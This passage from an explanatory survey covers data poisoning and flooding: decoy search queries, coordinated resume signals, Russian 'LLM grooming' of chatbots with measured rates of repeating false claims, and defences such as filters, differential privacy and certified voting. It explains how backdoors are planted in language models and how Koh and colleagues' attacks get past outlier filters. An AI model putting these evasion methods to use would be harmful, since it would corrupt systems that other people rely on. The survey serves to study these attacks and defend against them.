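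Other studies they review found that dilution weakens some kinds of poison. In one, a backdoor planted through human ratings of a model's answers failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. In another, subliminal learning nearly stopped when 25% of the data came from a model without the trait. The effect of clean data therefore depends on the number of clean examples, the kind of poison, and what the clean examples have in common with the poison.

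## When does flooding a system with data work?

A backdoor can work with a few hundred examples because almost nothing in the clean data contradicts them. But a flood usually has to outweigh data that contradict it, so its effect depends on how much other data the system counts.

Suppose a search engine estimates people's interests from their queries. Hiking makes up 10% of all queries, but one user makes 40 hiking queries out of 100. In a profile built only from this user's queries, hiking makes up 40%. If the search engine instead pools the queries of a million users who make 100 each, this user's 30 extra hiking queries raise hiking's share by only 0.00003 percentage points.

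A deliberate flood also changes the user's profile far more than the pooled model. If 10 of the user's 100 queries are about cooking and a program sends 400 more cooking queries, cooking rises from 10% to 82% of the profile and hiking falls to 8%. In the pooled model, cooking gains about 0.0004 percentage points. The search engine can limit the damage to the profile by capping the number of queries it counts on any topic. With a cap of 50, cooking reaches only 36%.

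### Hiding among decoys

Some people flood their own profiles to hide what they search for. Suppose the hiker instead sends 400 decoy queries, drawn at random from everything people search for. Roughly 40 will be about hiking, so the profile now has 80 hiking queries out of 500, or 16%.

An observer who knows the number of decoys and their mix of topics can undo most of this. The observer expects 40 hiking queries among the decoys, subtracts them from the 80, and is left with 40 out of 100 real queries. The number of hiking decoys varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6, so the estimate is 40%, give or take 6 points. In general, with n real queries and D decoys, of which a share q is on the topic,

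estimated share = (all queries on the topic − D × q) / n

and the typical error is √(D × q × (1−q)) / n.

| Real queries | Decoys | Share of hiking in the profile | Observer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 16% | 40%, give or take 6 points |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10.3% | 40%, give or take 30 points |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 16% | 40%, give or take 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10.3% | 40%, give or take 9.5 points |

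With 100 decoys for every real query, the observer can hardly tell the hiker from an average user at first. But the observer's estimate improves as the hiker keeps searching, because the real queries add up faster than the chance variation in the decoys.

Decoys protect single queries better than the profile. In the first row, half of the hiking queries are decoys, so the observer can't tell whether a particular one is real. This protection disappears for unusual topics. If the user makes five queries about a disease that accounts for one in 10,000 queries across all users, the 400 decoys will include an average of 0.04 queries about it, so all five are almost certainly real.

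### Separating TrackMeNot's decoys from real queries

In 2006, AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users. TrackMeNot, a free browser extension, came out the same year. It hides a user's searches among automatic ones, whose words it takes from the web (Howe and Nissenbaum, 2008). It also imitates some habits of human searchers, such as sending several related queries in quick succession. People had downloaded it over 350,000 times by 2008. A later paper, *TrackMeNot* (2011), concedes that the first versions were fairly simple and gave no strong guarantee of privacy.

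The subtraction example assumes that each decoy looks just like a real query. Peddinti and Saxena (2010) tested whether TrackMeNot's decoys do in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*. They replayed one month of queries from each of 60 users in the AOL data while a copy of TrackMeNot ran alongside. They then trained ordinary classifiers on each user's previous two months of queries and on 42,334 decoys from a separate copy of the program.

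On average, the classifiers correctly identified 48.88% of the real queries and misclassified only 0.02% of the decoys as real. If a user made 100 real queries among 10,000 decoys, such a classifier would label about 49 real queries and two decoys as real. The search engine would miss about half of the user's real queries, but nearly all the queries it labelled as real would be.

Sending more decoys did not help in a test with one user. Logistic regression identified 56.25% of the real queries whether TrackMeNot sent 30 decoys an hour or ten a minute. It classified each query by its words, so it could filter out any number of decoys similar to those in its training data.

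The attack depended on having the user's own history. When Peddinti and Saxena trained the classifiers on someone else's, the classifiers recognised none of the real queries of the three users tested. The share of real queries recognised also varied between users, from under 10% to all of them. The real queries dated from 2006, while the decoys drew on later news feeds, which may have made the two easier to tell apart. Peddinti and Saxena thought this didn't matter, since most queries have little to do with the date.

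*TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all* (2012) grouped queries by meaning and could separate some of the real ones from the decoys. *Your Interests According to Google* (2016) points out that decoys covering too many subjects don't resemble normal behaviour, which gives an observer another way to filter them. Part of the problem is how the decoys are designed, since *Distortion Search* (2025) proposes a different way of generating them and reports that classifiers recognised its decoys less reliably than TrackMeNot's.

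Houssiau and colleagues report in *Web Privacy* that a review of such tools for web search concluded that every one it evaluated was flawed and could reveal sensitive information. They add that some developers, including TrackMeNot's, have described their aim as protest against mass data collection rather than strong protection for each user.

### Ten copies of one report

A flood can also make a false claim look well supported. Suppose a claim has a 10% probability of being true, and a news site is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds from 1/9 to 3/9, which is a probability of 25%. A second, independent report raises the probability to 50%.

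Now suppose nine other sites copy the first report. A system that treats all ten as independent triples the odds ten times and gets a probability of 99.98%. The correct probability is still 25%, because a site that copies everything would have carried the story whether or not it was true. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so it adds no evidence. Naive Bayes makes the same mistake with related words inside a single message.

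Many sources are only partly dependent. They might interview different witnesses but rely on the same official statement. If several sources estimate the same number, with errors of similar size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n estimates is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Number of sources | Worth, if ρ = 0 | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 | Worth, if ρ = 0.5 |
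|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand sources give the reader no more information than two independent ones, and three independent sources are better than any number of sources with that correlation.

Sources can also agree because someone has silenced the ones that disagree. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, gives this as a reason for filtering Russian-language web pages on some political topics. Most such pages come from inside Russia, where the law suppresses other views, so their agreement is weak evidence of what people there think. A model that learns from word frequencies would treat that agreement as consensus.

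### False reports

Mail services let users report spam and mark messages in the spam folder as legitimate. Few people do either, so a group of accounts can have influence far out of proportion to its size. Suppose 100,000 people receive a spam message, 2,000 report it as spam and 100 mark it as legitimate, so 95% of the reports are correct. If the spammer also controls 5,000 accounts that receive the message and mark it as legitimate, those accounts make up less than 5% of the recipients but send 70% of the reports, and the share of correct reports falls to 28%.

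It can take even fewer false reports to block wanted mail, because hardly anyone reports a message they are happy with. If a newsletter has 10 spam reports and 30 reports that it is legitimate, 300 false spam reports raise the share of spam reports from 25% to 91%.

If the filter retrains on these reports, the spammer supplies the labels as well as the text, unlike in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. A limit of one report per account doesn't help, because the spammer has thousands of accounts. The service would have to detect that one person controls the accounts and count them as one source.

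### Users who act together

Real people who coordinate can have the same leverage. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied freelancers on a platform that uses a classifier to tag their resumes with skills. One freelancer's edits have almost no effect on a classifier trained on everyone's resumes. But a group can agree to pair the same unusual signal, such as a rare character, with a certain skill label in all their resumes. If the classifier learns the association, it will give that label to anyone who adds the signal.

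Let α be the group's share of the data, and ξ the share of ordinary resumes that happen to contain the signal. Among those ordinary resumes, the desired label may be less common than another one. Call the largest such gap Δ, which is at most 1. A classifier that matches the data perfectly gives the desired label wherever the group's resumes outweigh this gap. From that, Hardt and colleagues derive a lower limit on the group's success rate:

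success rate ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1−α) / α

Suppose there are 30,000 resumes, and three from outside the group contain its signal. In the worst case, with Δ = 1, a group of 30 is guaranteed a success rate of about 90%, and a group of 300 about 99%. The guarantee depends on the number of group members per outsider with the same signal, not on the size of the platform. It is weaker for a classifier that matches the data imperfectly, and Hardt and colleagues corrected the size of this reduction in a 2024 revision.

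In experiments with almost 30,000 real resumes and ten computing skills, researchers trained a language model more than 2,000 times. Altering fewer than 100 resumes was enough for near-perfect success. The position of the signal in a resume hardly mattered, as long as none of the unaltered resumes contained it.

Freelancers often can't choose their own labels, so in a second version only members who already have the desired label insert the signal. This also worked reliably but took a few hundred resumes. In both versions, the signal competes with anything else in a resume that suggests a different label. Replacing some of the labels with random ones weakened those competing clues, and a smaller group was then enough.

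Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because the users are pursuing their own legitimate interests. But the technique is the same as planting a backdoor, and a platform might see little difference.

A coordinated group can influence a system without making it much worse for others. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a campaign, so far tested only in simulation, in which music listeners alter their playlists to influence a platform's recommendations. The effect was small with one altered playlist but large with many, and other users' recommendations stayed largely the same.

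Several groups may also want different things from the same classifier. If 60 resumes link a signal to one skill and 40 link it to another, a classifier that picks the most common label will predict the first skill when it sees the signal. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to such cases, where the outcome depends on the sizes of the groups and how far their goals agree. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) continues this work.

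### Privacy protection also weakens groups

A platform might unintentionally make coordination harder. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. At each step of training, the method reduces the influence of any example that would change the model too much, then adds random noise.

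A number called the privacy budget sets the strength of the guarantee. With a budget of 1, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e (about 2.7), apart from a small chance of failure. For ten records, the factor can be as large as e¹⁰ (about 22,000), so the guarantee limits one person's influence far more than a group's.

In experiments with resumes, bank customers, handwritten digits and photographs, stronger privacy always meant a group needed more members to succeed. It also made the classifiers less accurate. Solanki and colleagues conclude that a firm can't rely on privacy methods to keep groups from having significant influence, unless it accepts a model too inaccurate to compete. Members of a group may want some of this protection, since it makes them harder to identify.

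### Flooding the web that chatbots search

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a publisher can influence them without getting anything into their training data. The best-known suspected attempt is by the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. The sites published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to a report by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard (reproduced in the AI Incident Database). One of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder.

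The network has fewer sources than sites. It republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). If 150 sites carry the same statement from one ministry, they provide no more evidence than the ministry's statement alone.

Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, who study disinformation, suspect that the real audience is software. They coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web to influence language models, as they explain in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Leaked documents show that a Russian contractor called the Social Design Agency had the same idea. It planned about 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms, according to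 Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Bloomberg. The documents don't show whether the plan would have worked.

NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. In March 2025, it reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

### Volume, or a lack of competing sources?

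In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute both the figure and the explanation. They object that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation. In their view, chatbots cite such sites mainly on topics where reliable sources have published little or nothing, known as "data voids".

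In April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots. Five questions came from NewsGuard, five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, and three concerned claims that major news outlets had already debunked. The researchers asked each chatbot every question eight times, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for 416 answers in total. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four answers did both, citing the Pravda site to support the false claim.

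All 34 links appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions (14) or the closely matched ones (20). Nearly all were from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot, which suggests that how a chatbot selects its sources matters as much as what is on the web. The answers often gave the sites too much credibility. Of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without supporting the claim, a third presented Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports".

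Like copied reports, the 416 answers are less evidence than they seem because many of them repeat each other. Three of the chatbots gave nearly the same verdict every time they got the same question, so the effective sample size is closer to 52, the number of chatbot-question pairs. Counting links also misses claims that a model absorbed in training. Google's Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 supporting answers but almost none of the links.

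Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming worked, the links would appear for all kinds of questions. That isn't quite right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a chatbot bases its answer on ten pages, picked at random from all those on the topic:

| Genuine pages on the topic | Planted pages | Planted pages among the ten, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 1.3 |
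| 2 | 10 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 150 | 9.9 |

Real search engines rank pages instead of picking them at random, so the true figures would differ. But even a flood spread evenly over all topics would show up mainly on topics with few other pages. On the neglected topic, ten pages are enough to dominate the answer, and the next 140 hardly change it. A huge total is still useful to a propagandist because it can cover thousands of such topics.

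The two explanations therefore overlap. Lawfare describes them as one process, in which a story first saturates fringe websites and then fills a gap in the coverage AI systems draw on. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, likewise cites research suggesting that hostile states target these gaps. The evidence suggests that volume alone does not sway answers on every subject. The German broadcaster NDR counted more than 800,000 German-language articles from the Pravda network in three years. Yet chatbots cited the network for only two of the 30 questions NDR asked, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

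### When the event never happened

An invented event always begins as a gap in the data, because no honest reporter has written about it. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), researchers asked two models whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Some of Mistral Large's eight answers found no evidence for the claim, while others stated it as fact. Claude Sonnet 5 reported the claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry. It was right to add this, because reports that all repeat one source should count as one.

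GDI asked only about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered. On contested or false claims, it collected 128 answers from each model:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of these, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| Of these, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |

Claude therefore presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%. The 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found should be compared with these figures, not with the 70%. The difference doesn't show that chatbots have become more likely to present false claims as true since 2025, because GDI tested different models and chose questions on which they were most likely to fail.

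A false claim can also reach a model's answers without a network of 150 sites. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda outfit under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% refuted them. In one case, a Mistral model cited the foundation's own material for a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency. Demos also warns about false material on websites that look trustworthy, where a single page may influence answers more than many pages on an obscure site.

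GDI tried removing the flood by keeping 191 known sites out of Claude's search results. The sites then appeared in only one of 34 answers, down from 30. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), though 34 answers are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The claims may have reached the model through other sites that repeated them.

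Neither GDI nor Alyukov and colleagues varied the number of planted pages while keeping the topic the same. That experiment would show how much difference extra planted pages make once a gap exists, and how many independent articles it takes to close the gap.

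## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Correcting for known flip rates works on label noise but not on poisoning, because a poisoner picks the examples. Defences against poisoning limit the influence of each source or example, remove suspicious examples, or combine many models so that a few bad examples can't change the result. Most of them also make it harder for a classifier to learn from unusual but correct data.

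### Limits on each source

Suppose a classifier learns from 10,000 honest websites with 20 documents each, and an attacker adds one site with 50,000 documents. That site supplies 20% of the data. With a cap of 50 documents per site, its share falls to 0.025%, and the attacker would need 1,000 sites to get back to 20%.

A cap is therefore weaker when new sources are cheaper to create, so it works better for domains that cost money than for free email accounts. It also does little against attacks that need few examples. An attacker could spread the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models over 250 sites and stay within any cap, while a medical library with 5,000 documents would lose 99% of them.

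Removing duplicates stops ten copies of one report from counting as ten reports. Exact copies are easy to find, but paraphrases are harder. Deduplication may also delete real evidence, for example when ten customers independently write "arrived broken".

A provenance check tests whether data come from their apparent source. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a study in which Carlini and colleagues showed how such a check can fail. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on them have expired. An attacker who bought expired domains could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. The maintainers of such a list can store a digital fingerprint of each image and reject downloads that no longer match. This catches later swaps but not images that were malicious from the start, and it also rejects images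 that someone has merely resized.

### Limits on each example's influence

Suppose an adversary replaces values in the list 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 with 1,000, starting with the lowest. The trimmed mean below drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

| Values replaced | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 152 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 294 | 209 | 12 |
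| 3 | 435 | 407 | 13 |
| 4 | 577 | 605 | 1,000 |

The breakdown point is the smallest share of values an adversary must replace to move the result as far as they like. Here it is 1/7 for the mean, 2/7 for the trimmed mean and 4/7 for the median. For long lists, it approaches zero for the mean and 1/2 for the median. For a trimmed mean that drops 10% of the values at each end, it is about 10%.

Below its breakdown point, the median can still move, as it does here from 10 to 13, but it stays within the range of the clean values. This resistance to extreme values is a drawback when those values are real. If nine policyholders claim nothing and one claims 50,000, the mean claim is 5,000 and the median is zero. An insurer that set its premiums by the median would not collect enough to pay its claims.

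Clipping applies a similar idea to training. At each step, every example pulls on the model's weights, and clipping shortens any pull that exceeds a limit. In a batch of 100 examples, one poisoned example with a pull of 500 adds 5 to the average pull, but only 0.01 if the limit is 1. Thirty poisoned examples that pull in the same direction still add 0.30. Clipping also weakens the pull of clean examples that the model gets badly wrong, which may be the most useful ones for training.

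Differential privacy, the noisy training method that Solanki and colleagues studied, also limits what a poisoner can do. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a guarantee against poisoning. They measure the attacker's failure by a cost that is zero if the learned model is exactly what the attacker wants and grows as the model departs from that. For a privacy budget b and m poisoned examples,

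average cost after poisoning ≥ e^(−mb) × average cost before poisoning

The proof changes the training set one example at a time. Each change can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^b, so it can't reduce the average cost by more than that factor, and m changes can't reduce it by more than e^(mb). To cut the cost to a tenth, an attacker therefore needs at least ln(10)/b examples:

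| Privacy budget | Minimum number of poisoned examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 231 |

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows all the training data and the learning method, as long as they can't predict the random noise. The common version of differential privacy that allows a small chance of failure gives weaker protection, and a limited number of poisoned examples might then reduce the cost to zero.

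Ma and colleagues also attacked two kinds of private learner and succeeded when they could poison enough examples. Their attacks did less damage than the formula allows, either because the formula overstates the possible damage or because better attacks exist. This defence reduces accuracy, since a smaller privacy budget requires more noise.

### Why outlier filters miss coordinated poison

Many defenders try to remove poison before training by discarding the examples that look most unusual, perhaps 5% of each class. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters, which score an example by:

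- its distance from the average of its class
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages
- how badly a model trained on all the data fits it
- how far it departs from the main patterns of variation in the data
- its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour

Older attacks, whose designers hadn't considered filters, failed against these defences. Koh and colleagues then designed three attacks that got past them. With 3% poisoned data, the error of a linear support vector machine rose from 3% to 24% on Enron email and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

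The neighbour filter is the easiest to evade. If nearly all examples lie between 0 and 10, a single example at 100 is at least 90 away from its fifth-nearest neighbour. But if there are six examples at 100, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so the filter treats all six as normal. Concentrating the poison like this does not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, poison at two distinct points can do as much damage as poison spread over many.

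Filters based on class averages are harder to fool this way, because a small amount of poison hardly moves an average. The attacker can instead search for the most harmful examples that the filter will accept. In the earlier example of a classifier with its threshold halfway between two averages, 30 poisoned examples at −20 moved the threshold by 0.59. If a filter rejects everything below −2, the attacker can place all 30 at −2, where the filter removes none of them but still reduces the shift to 0.085.

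An attacker can evade a filter that discards badly fitting examples by first choosing a bad classifier as the goal, then using only poison that this classifier fits well. Once training has reached the bad classifier, the poison no longer looks suspicious. Stronger limits on the size of the weights can help the attacker, because they make it harder for the classifier to fit the poison separately from the clean data.

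These attackers had large advantages because they knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. The filters were also automatic, and a person might have noticed something odd. Still, the results show that a filter's success against old attacks is weak evidence that it will stop someone who has studied it. Nelson and colleagues' Reject On Negative Impact, which judged messages by their effect on a small filter, similarly stopped dictionary attacks but not focused ones.

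Language models are also hard to defend against poisoning. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, concludes that defences during training remain largely ineffective against poisoned data that looks statistically normal. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports a poisoning attack that can survive defences applied to the data, even when the defender knows the attack and its target.

### What a few verified examples add

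Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, gives the filter a small set of examples that an expert has identified as clean or poisoned, which the training data alone can't provide. They used only 22 examples in their main experiments: two clean images from each of ten classes and two poisoned images.

SAGE first trains a network on a separate collection of images to place similar images close together. It then compares every training image with the 22 verified ones. Each verified image gets a weight of e^(τ × similarity), where τ controls how much the closest matches count. A training image's poison score is the share of the total weight that belongs to verified poisons, and SAGE removes the image if its score is at least 0.5.

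Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to each of the two verified poisons and 0.6 to each of the 20 clean images. Its poison score is 0.83, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisons is only 0.7, the score is 0.27 and SAGE keeps the image.

The researchers tested SAGE on 50,000 small photographs, 500 of them poisoned to make the classifier mislabel one chosen image. The poisoned images looked normal and had correct labels. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 against each of three attacks. It cut the attacks' success rate from 15–100% of trials to at most 5%. SAGE removed 1.5–2.0% of the training data, and between a third and a half of the removed images were clean. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

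The amount of clean data lost matters when comparing filters. SAGE and an older filter called EPIC both reduced one attack's success rate to 5%, but SAGE removed about 900 images and EPIC removed about 20,000.

Backdoors were harder to stop. SAGE reduced their success rate from about 90–94% to between 13% and 46%, depending on the attack. Another filter, FLARE, reduced it further on all four attacks but left the classifier only 46–55% accurate on ordinary images.

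Someone still has to find the first two poisoned images. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered images but correct labels. SAGE therefore suits an investigation after an attack better than a first inspection. It also relies on the other poisons resembling the verified ones. An attacker could make the poisons more varied, although this would make them somewhat less effective. The researchers haven't tested SAGE against such an attack, or when one of the "clean" examples is poisoned.

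### Proving a prediction safe by voting

A certificate doesn't depend on recognising the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain one as follows:

1. A hash function, which always turns the same input into the same number, assigns each labeled example to one of k parts.
2. The defender trains one model on each part, with fixed random settings so that the same part always produces the same model.
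3. All k models classify the query, and the label with the most votes wins. A fixed rule settles ties.

The hash must depend only on the example. If the defender cut a list into k consecutive parts, one new example near the top could shift every later example and change every part. With this hash, adding or removing an example changes only one part, and so at most one vote.

Suppose 100 models vote 60–40 for "spam". Nine added examples can change at most nine votes, which leaves a result of 51–49. A tenth could produce a tie, which the tie rule might settle the other way. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old one leaves its part and the new one may enter another. The same 60–40 vote is therefore safe against nine additions but only four replacements. In general,

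number of changes tolerated = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

The defender doesn't need a clean training set to compute this certificate. If the observed vote is 60–40 and the data contain at most nine added poisoned examples, removing them would not change the winner. The winning answer could still be wrong, because the certificate shows only that the poison made no difference.

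The table gives results for handwritten digits, small colour photographs and German traffic signs. The last column shows the largest number of images that can be added or removed with the classifier still guaranteed to be right on at least half of the test images.

| Task and training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
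| Digits, 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs, 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs, 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The defence tolerates changes equal to about 0.8% of the training set on the digits, but only 0.02% on the photographs. With k models, it can't tolerate more than k/2 changes even when all the models agree, so guaranteeing against many changes requires splitting the data into many parts. Each part then holds less data, so the models become less accurate and agree less often. On the photographs, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the guarantee. The 70% accuracy is also far below the 95% or so that Han and colleagues' undefended networks reached on the same photographs, although part of this gap may come from using a different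 network.

If the attacker can change only labels, all the models can share what is learned from the images themselves. Levine and Feizi learned general visual features from all the images without their labels, then trained each model with the labels from its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version tolerated 392 flipped labels on the photographs and was 89.0% accurate. On the easier task of distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, it guaranteed 95.5% accuracy even if an attacker flipped 5,952 of the 13,007 labels.

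Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, partition voting is nearly as good as any defence can be. If a learner needs 500 clean examples to classify a query, a training set of 50,000 can be split into 100 parts of sufficient size. A unanimous vote then tolerates about 50 changes, while the conjectured limit is on the order of 100. Wang and colleagues point out that partition voting gets this close to the limit only with the most data-efficient learner, which engineers rarely have. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by assigning each example to several models by a fixed rule.

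A vote among only a few models guarantees little protection. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested partition voting with five parts against the poisoning of malware detectors, and found that this and other existing defences gave only limited protection. With five models, the guarantee covers at most two added examples, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem.

### Certificates for backdoors

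Partition voting also covers backdoors, under a condition that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) makes explicit. The vote handles a message with a trigger like any other query. If the models would classify the message correctly by a large enough margin without any poison, the poison can't change the answer. But if the trigger alone is enough to fool clean models, the certificate only guarantees that the poison can't change their wrong answer.

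Other methods train each model on a random subset of the data instead of a fixed part. Suppose an attacker alters 60 of 60,000 training images, and each model learns from 100 images drawn at random with replacement. About 9.5% of the models will receive at least one altered image. Even if the attacker controls all of those models' votes, any label that leads by more than 19 percentage points is safe.

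*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines random subsets with random noise. If the attacker can change each image only slightly, the noise makes an altered image hard to distinguish from the original. An f-divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. One example is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event.

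Suppose an attacker can change an image by a total length of 1, and the noise on each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise reduces the total variation distance for one altered image from 1 to 0.68. Averaged over the number of altered images a model might draw, any label's vote share can change by at most 6.6 percentage points, down from 9.5. A lead of more than 13 points is therefore enough to guarantee the prediction. To cover a trigger, the method also adds noise to the query.

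The framework can use other divergences that give stronger certificates, and it handles limits on changes to inputs, labels and queries together. It also reproduces several earlier certificates as special cases. For a classifier of the digits 1 and 7, an earlier method that added noise without taking subsets gave no guarantee against backdoors once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. Rose and Oprea's method still guaranteed over 45% accuracy when 2% were poisoned. That is a clear improvement, but a program that always answered "1" would be right about half the time regardless of poisoning.

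The guarantee requires a great deal of computing. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for digits and 1,000 for photographs, all on small images. They estimate the vote from a finite number of models, so they accept a 0.1% chance that the estimate is wrong. The benefit of noise fades quickly as the attacker's changes get larger, and for digits it had nearly disappeared for changes of length 2. Adding noise to the labels improved on random subsets alone only when there were two classes.

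*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes a way to certify predictions without retraining many models. The method works with unmodified training and, under its stated assumptions, certifies every safe prediction and no others. Its search can take exponentially long in the worst case.

### Certificates for naive Bayes

Naive Bayes is simple enough that an exact certificate can be computed quickly. Bian, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data*, studied training tables with missing values. A prediction is certified if it stays the same however those values are filled in.

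Suppose an insurer wants to predict whether a customer under 30 who lives in the United States will stay. It has records of 100 customers who stayed and 100 who left:

| | Stayed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be under 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Age missing | 5 | 10 |
| Known to live in the US | 70 | 50 |
| Residence missing | 10 | 10 |

If each missing value has two possibilities, there are 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, ways to fill the 35 gaps. The insurer only has to check the worst case for "stay". This case assumes that none of the missing values match the new customer for "stay", which gives 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, and that they all match for "leave", which gives 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. "Stay" still scores higher, so the prediction is certain.

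This test identifies every safe prediction, because the worst case for one label and the best case for the other involve different customers' records and so can occur together. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the table, plus a small amount for each query, so the insurer can certify many predictions quickly.

An attacker instead wants to delete the fewest values that make a prediction uncertain. For a single query, this minimum is also easy to find. Suppose the table is complete and contains only the known counts above. The products are 60 × 70 = 4,200 for "stay" and 40 × 50 = 2,000 for "leave". Deleting the ages of 32 young customers who stayed could lower the first product to 28 × 70 = 1,960, which is below 2,000. Deleting values for customers who left would take 40 deletions. Bian and colleagues prove that the attacker never gains by mixing the two approaches, so 32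 is the minimum. Therefore, no change to 31 or fewer values can reverse this prediction.

With several queries, finding the attack with the fewest deletions becomes NP-complete once there are at least three features. Deleting one value can affect every query that shares it, so the attacker has to choose deletions that together cover all the queries. The proof again uses the problem of choosing the fewest junctions that touch every road. Each road becomes a query and each junction a feature value, so two queries share a value when their roads meet. Deleting a value makes the prediction uncertain for every query whose road touches that junction, so the smallest attack gives the smallest set of junctions.

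This doesn't protect the classifier much, since an attacker can solve each query separately and combine the deletions, which is fast but may take more deletions than necessary. In experiments on ten public data sets, Bian and colleagues also found that deleting a small share of the values was often enough to make a single prediction uncertain. Their guarantee covers missing or altered feature values, but not added examples or wrong labels.

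### Rare lies and rare truths

The voting guarantee applies to true examples as well as false ones, so nine added examples can't change a 60–40 vote even if they are corrections. Suppose a model needs just one example to learn a new fact, and votes for the old answer without it. With 100 parts, it takes about 70 examples of the fact before more than half of the models have been trained on one.

Other defences have the same side effect. A private learner can't respond strongly to any single report, including the first report of a rare drug reaction. If 1% of a company's mail is in Welsh, a filter that removes the most unusual 5% of messages may remove all the Welsh ones, and the classifier then has no basis for judging the next Welsh message.

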